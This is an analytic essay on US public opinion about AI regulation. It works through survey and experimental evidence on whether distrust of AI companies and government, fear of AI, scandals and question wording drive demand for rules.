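Gallup asked Americans about cooperation on developing AI rather than overseeing it. The largest share (42%) wanted the US to work with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, while 19% preferred a smaller group of close allies and 14% wanted the US to work alone. Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to choose the broad coalition (58% vs. 30%), but only 19% of Republicans wanted the US to work alone.

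### What do people who distrust both want?

People who distrust both AI companies and the government might want independent experts, courts, a ban or no regulation. None of these surveys reports this group's preferences separately, but the published figures narrow the possibilities for Americans.

Pew's figures of 59% and 67% imply that at least 26% of Americans lack confidence in both. The share would be about 40% if the two kinds of distrust were unrelated, and it is probably higher because they usually go together.

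Suppose 40% of the public distrusts both companies and the government. In Verasight's poll, 11% opposed independent review of powerful AI systems. Even if all of those opponents were in the distrustful group, the remaining 29% of the public in that group would still support review, which is almost three-quarters of the group. About 20% opposed letting the federal government block a risky system, so at least half of the group would support giving it that power. This calculation treats two polls as if they had surveyed the same people, and Verasight's questions didn't mention any costs. Still, the result fits the argument of Aghion and colleagues that people will give power to a government they don't expect to use it well.

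About 10% of voters in the Fox News poll chose no regulation at all. Even if all of them distrusted both institutions, they would make up only about a quarter of the people who do.

The evidence on bans is mixed. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 1 in 5 adults trusted no one for guidance on AI safety. This answer was most common among people who thought AI as capable as human experts should never be developed, or should be developed only once it was shown to be safe and controllable. That suggests a link between general distrust and wanting to stop AI, though fear of AI may have led people to distrust everyone who talks about it.

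Bullock and colleagues' results suggest that people who distrust both companies and government support bans more than average only if they also distrust AI itself. The coefficients imply that people whose trust in companies and in government is one standard deviation below average support bans slightly less than average (−0.20 + 0.11 = −0.09 standard deviations). If their trust in AI is equally low, they support bans more than average (−0.09 + 0.39 = +0.30). Distrust of government alone lowers support for bans, perhaps because a government would have to enforce them.

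A new conjoint experiment could test these possibilities directly by adding independent experts and courts to the list of overseers, and a ban and no regulation to the list of policies. Lundgren and Tallberg asked the same people about their confidence in government, technology companies and the United Nations, so they could check without a new survey whether those who distrust both their government and the companies are the ones who prefer international rules.

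## Does distrust cause the demand for AI regulation?

In 2023, Americans who distrusted AI companies were more in favour of slowing AI down. Distrust may have caused this support, but fear of AI may instead have caused both, since someone who thinks AI could kill her has reason to distrust the people building it and to want it slowed down. Rules may also change trust, if people's opinion of companies and officials depends on how well the law already controls them. Part of the link may also come from how pollsters ask their questions.

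If distrust causes the demand for regulation, an AI company that earned the public's trust would face fewer calls for regulation. If fear causes both the distrust and the demand, earning trust would change little unless people also became less afraid.

### Fear of AI

In the data from Bullock and colleagues, the coefficient linking trust in companies to support for slowing AI weakens from −0.27 to −0.14 when the researchers hold perceived risk constant. Two very different explanations would produce this change, so it doesn't establish that fear accounts for half of the link.

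Fear of AI may come before distrust. For example, a woman might read about the dangers of AI and become afraid, and her fear might make her both suspicious of AI companies and keen on regulation. In that case, fear is a confounder (a common cause of both), so part of the link between distrust and demand for regulation isn't causal. Holding fear constant is the right way to remove that part.

Suppose distrust comes before fear. A person learns that a company hid a safety problem, concludes that its products are more dangerous than she had thought, and therefore wants them regulated. Fear is then a mediator, a step between distrust and the demand for regulation, so holding fear constant hides part of distrust's effect.

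The raw correlation between trust in companies and support for slowing AI is −0.41. With perceived risk as the only other predictor, the formula used earlier splits it into two parts:

−0.41 ≈ −0.21 (among people who see equal risk) − 0.20 (through perceived risk)

If fear only acts as a cause of both trust and support, a rise of one standard deviation in trust would lower support by about 0.21 standard deviations. If trust affects fear, which in turn affects support, and fear plays no other role, the same rise would lower support by 0.41. Fear could play both roles, and other causes could make either estimate too high. Bullock and colleagues say their data did not allow them to test causes.

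Fear is a worse explanation for the link with trust in government. Holding perceived risk constant also shrinks the coefficient on the government trust index, from +0.23 to +0.16. It can shrink this way only if people who trust the government more see more risk in AI than others with the same level of trust in companies and AI. The published figures imply a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations (0.07 ÷ 0.49). If fear simply made people distrust everyone involved with AI, we would expect people who trust the government more to see less risk. The coefficient on the single trust question barely changes, from 0.09 to 0.08.

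Fear also can't account for all of the demand, because many people who aren't pessimistic about AI want more regulation too. These are the figures from the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of February and March 2026:

| Expected impact of AI on the US over 10 years | Share of Americans | Say the government has done "too little" to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 7% | 43% |
| Somewhat positive | 11% | 47% |
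| Equally positive and negative | 32% | 57% |
| Somewhat negative | 20% | 79% |
| Very negative | 22% | 83% |

Just under half of the people who said "too little" did not expect AI's impact to be negative. If everyone had answered as the optimists did, the overall share saying "too little" would have been about 45% instead of 65%. So pessimism may explain about 20 percentage points of the demand for regulation, and something else has to explain the rest.

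People who use AI a lot want regulation almost as often as people who avoid it. In June and July, Annenberg found that 63% of heavy users said there was "too little" regulation, compared with 70% of light users and 71% of non-users. Only 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, so at least 34% (63 − 29) said "too little" without expecting a negative impact. Still, using AI doesn't seem to stop people from worrying about it. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 48% of daily users were worried about AI, almost the same share as among all Americans.

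Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both surveys. Over those four months, the share who opposed new data centres in their area rose by 12.5 points, while the share who expected AI to be bad for the country hardly changed. People can evidently become much less willing to accept something AI companies want without becoming more pessimistic about AI in general. The share answering "too little" on regulation rose by 3.4 points, slightly less than the margin of error. It would be more useful to know whether the people who became more pessimistic also began asking for more regulation, but Annenberg published only averages.

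Fear may affect both whether people want rules and what they want the rules to do. In the survey by Lundgren and Tallberg, people who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to support regulating it. In the conjoint experiment, they also preferred safety over innovation more strongly. So did people who thought AI's consequences were unpredictable or expected it to affect them personally.

Experiments can show whether fear causes distrust. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) describes a suitable design. Researchers told some participants about the benefits of using AI in public administration, and told some of those participants about a problem as well, such as people being unable to contest its decisions. The researchers expected the warnings to lower trust in government. A similar experiment could warn people about the dangers of AI and then ask how much they trust the companies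 that build it.

### Experiments on scandals, pollution and jobs

The closest thing to an experiment on distrust of AI companies concerns Facebook. In *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream*, Culpepper, Lee and Shandler (2026) surveyed 3,986 people in France, Germany, the UK and the US. They randomly assigned some to read an article about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained private information on as many as 87 million Facebook users. The others read a neutral article about a retailer, such as Office Depot.

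Everyone then answered four questions about regulating technology companies, one of which mentioned fewer innovations as a downside. In all four countries, people who had read about the scandal wanted more regulation than those who had not. On a scale from 1 to 5, the effect was 0.32 points in the US and 0.10 in the UK. It was about as large on the political right as on the left.

Among people who read about the scandal, the share who strongly supported regulation rose from 36% in an earlier survey to 50% for centrists and conservatives, and from 53% to 63% for progressives. These figures don't include the control group, so some of the increase may have had causes other than the article.

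This is good evidence that news of corporate misconduct can raise demand for regulation, but weaker evidence that distrust does. Culpepper and colleagues argue that the article raised support by making people angry. It increased anger by 1.58 points, and each point of anger was associated with 0.144 more support for regulation. The product of the two, 0.23, is almost exactly the article's whole effect on support.

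But the researchers randomly assigned who read the article, not who became angry. The article probably also made people more distrustful and more worried about their data. If anger and distrust rose together, the effect calculated for anger includes any effect of distrust. The article also said that Facebook's parent company had escaped legal liability, so some readers may have wanted new rules because they had lost confidence in the existing ones.

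The scandal had a much smaller effect on people who were already angry at technology companies (0.13) than on people who were not (0.32). Since most Americans already distrust AI companies, the next AI scandal may change fewer minds than this experiment suggests. But Rutgers University reports that only 30% of Americans were angry about AI in August 2026, up from 19% in late 2024, which leaves many who could still become angry.

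Other experiments changed how harmful people thought AI was. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly showed some of 2,142 Americans a message about AI's high energy use or a message about how AI can save energy. On scales from −100 to 100, the negative message had these effects:

| Outcome | Average without a message | Effect of the negative message |
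|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI is good for the environment | +9 | −29 |
| Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | +42 | +5 |

A large change in beliefs about harm produced only a small increase in demand for regulation. That increase was only just statistically significant, and only because the researchers had committed in advance to testing only for an increase. The positive message lowered support by about 4 points, which was not statistically significant. It made little difference whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist.

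Energy use is an externality, so this result fits the model by Aghion and colleagues, in which people want more regulation when businesses can do more harm. The result is not evidence about trust, since even an honest company can use a lot of electricity.

Job losses seem to have a limited effect too. In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, Heinrich and Witko (2025) gave people news about how technology would affect either routine or white-collar work. On average, the news had only a modest effect on support for regulation, but the effect was strong among people who knew more about technology. In *Artificial Intelligence May Let Firms Struggle or Thrive*, Heinrich, Archer and Witko ran two follow-up experiments on whether people care about the fate of firms or of workers, and concluded that the fate of workers shapes people's policy views.

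No experiment appears to have changed people's trust in AI companies or in the government and then measured their support for AI rules. Perez-Truglia and Yusof are studying a related question in *Demand for Anti-Trust*, which runs until the end of December 2026. They give Americans different information about competition cases against companies such as Google, Apple and Meta, and measure support for enforcement. For trust in government, the closest evidence is still the experiments by Peyton and Devine, in which changing trust had almost no effect on support for redistribution.

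The change of president in 2025 was a kind of natural experiment, but support for regulating AI didn't rise until months after trust in the government shifted. The gap between the parties' confidence in the government had already reversed by March 2025. Yet YouGov found that 71% of Americans wanted AI to be more regulated in August 2025, almost the same as the 72% before the election. The share then rose to 79% by March 2026. Opposite changes in the two parties could have hidden an earlier effect, but the later rise probably had more to do with AI than with who was president.

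### Do rules change trust?

Many people argue that regulation creates trust. *Trust in AI* (2024), a review of research, describes the view that the public distrusts AI because nobody has built a system of rules that can guarantee AI is trustworthy. On this view, companies can't win trust just by explaining how their models work. To trust AI, people also need an authority that makes companies take their responsibilities seriously and checks what they do.

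The economists' model predicts the opposite, since the chance to collect bribes for permits makes people less civic.

Both claims could be true because they are about different kinds of trust. The review is about trust in AI and the organisations behind it, while Aghion and colleagues are writing about trust in people generally. An honest inspector could make people more comfortable with AI, while a licensing office that takes bribes could teach them that getting ahead requires cheating. A safety inspection could change someone's opinion of a chatbot within a day, but the economists' effect is slower because it works through how families raise their children.

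Fake enforcement may be worse than no enforcement because, according to the review, users may trust a company less if they think it is only pretending to follow ethical guidelines. The American companies that have agreed to hire their own auditors face this risk.

If good rules build trust, comparisons between countries could be misleading. People in a country with good AI laws might trust the companies and see no need for more rules, while people in a country with weak laws might distrust the companies and want more rules. Distrust would then seem to cause the demand for regulation, even though weak laws had caused both.

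People's beliefs about their country's laws can explain why some support AI regulation more than others who live under the same laws. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) used a Bayesian network, a statistical model of which survey answers depend on which others. Whether people thought the EU's rules were adequate was consistently among the strongest predictors of support for legal requirements. Political ideology was linked to support mainly through this belief. People who were interested in AI and looked for information about it knew more about EU regulation, but this did not directly make them more supportive.

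A network like this can't prove what causes what either, because the same data often fit several networks whose arrows point in different directions. Someone may want more rules because she thinks the existing ones are inadequate, or she may call them inadequate because she already wants more.

Certification would be easier to test than a whole law. Researchers could show everyone the same AI product, tell a random half that independent inspectors had approved it, and then ask everyone how much they trust it and how much regulation they want. The certificate might reassure people enough that they want fewer rules, or it might make them think the product is dangerous enough to need inspecting.

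### Costs, innovation and China

Support for regulation depends a great deal on what a question sets against it. Rutgers University asked Americans to choose between strict regulation because of AI's risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation. Stanford HAI reports an Ipsos question that set "protecting industries through regulation" against advancing science, medicine and other fields. The table compares the American answers with those from polls discussed earlier:

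| What the question set against regulation | For regulation | For the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (YouGov, August 2025) | 71% | 7% |
| Slower AI development (Gallup, 2025) | 80% | 9% |
| Slower AI development (English and colleagues, 2026) | 71% | 14% |
| Innovation (Rutgers University, August 2026) | 59% | 25% |
| Advances in science and medicine (Ipsos, 2025) | 44% | 53% |

Mentioning slower development barely reduces support for regulation, if at all, probably because many people would be happy for AI to develop more slowly. But nearly everyone wants medical advances. The Ipsos question also describes regulation as protecting *industries*, which is an odd way to describe a safety law. I suspect "protecting patients" would have drawn much more support.

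Survey wording can also favour regulation. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that three-quarters of Americans want strong regulation. Its wording compared industry self-regulation with oversight like that for medicines, which most people are used to having tested before they go on sale.

These polls also differ in their samples and in how much regulation they offered, so the table can't show exactly how much the wording matters. Experiments can isolate its effect by randomly assigning people to different wordings. In one, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues found that people who read about AI as "social progress" supported AI more than people who read about it as a "Pandora's box". Pictures of menacing robots from films made no difference by themselves.

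Competition with other countries weakens support for slowing down, but not necessarily support for rules that bind every country. In the Politico poll described earlier, Americans were split on whether to slow AI and risk falling behind. In a University of Maryland survey, 74% favoured a treaty banning weapons that fire without a human decision, even after being shown the argument that holding back could give enemies the upper hand. A treaty is meant to restrain those enemies too, and the proposal included an international agency to enforce it.

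Question wording changes the link between distrust and demand for regulation only if it affects distrustful and trusting people differently. If mentioning innovation lowers everyone's support by 15 points, distrustful people will still want more regulation by the same margin. Fairbrother and colleagues found that reactions did differ by trust for climate policy, where people with low political trust reacted most strongly to higher costs. The AI polls in the table don't break down their answers by trust, so they can't show whether wording creates or changes the link for AI.

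The order and subject of the survey questions could more directly create a link between distrust and support for regulation. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that their survey's focus on risk and safety may have steered people's answers. Someone who has just considered whether AI will cause human extinction may then trust AI companies less and be more willing to support bans. The researchers checked whether a single factor, such as a habit of answering every question the same way, could explain most of the variation in their main measures. It explained 37%, below the usual warning level of 50%, but they don't consider the test conclusive.

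### Why Pew and Ipsos get different answers

The gap between Ipsos's 31% and Pew's 44% in spring 2025 may come partly from one word. Ipsos asked about regulating AI "responsibly", which implies good intentions, while Pew asked about regulating it "effectively", which implies getting results. Someone who thinks the government could easily control AI companies but would use that power to reward its friends might answer yes to Pew's question and no to Ipsos's.

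In the data from Bullock and colleagues, support for slowing AI was more closely tied to belief in the government's *power* than to trust in it. Pew's wording, "effectively", is closer to power, and Ipsos's "responsibly" is closer to trust. The surveys differed in other ways too, so we can't tell how much of the 13-point gap comes from the wording.

Much of the apparent fall from 44% to 5% in Pew's February 2026 survey could come from its new answer options, because the 5% counts only people with at least "quite a bit" of confidence. Another 20% had "some", and many of them would presumably have said they trusted the government if they had to choose between trust and distrust. Counting all of them gives 25%, which is still 19 points below 44%. Those 19 points must come from people who moved into the less confident categories, either because they had lost confidence or because they chose "not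 too much" to describe mild trust.

CBS News asked the broader question of whether government policy would ensure that people use AI appropriately, and most Americans doubted that it would. A person could doubt this and still think highly of the regulator, since no law can stop every student from cheating with a chatbot.
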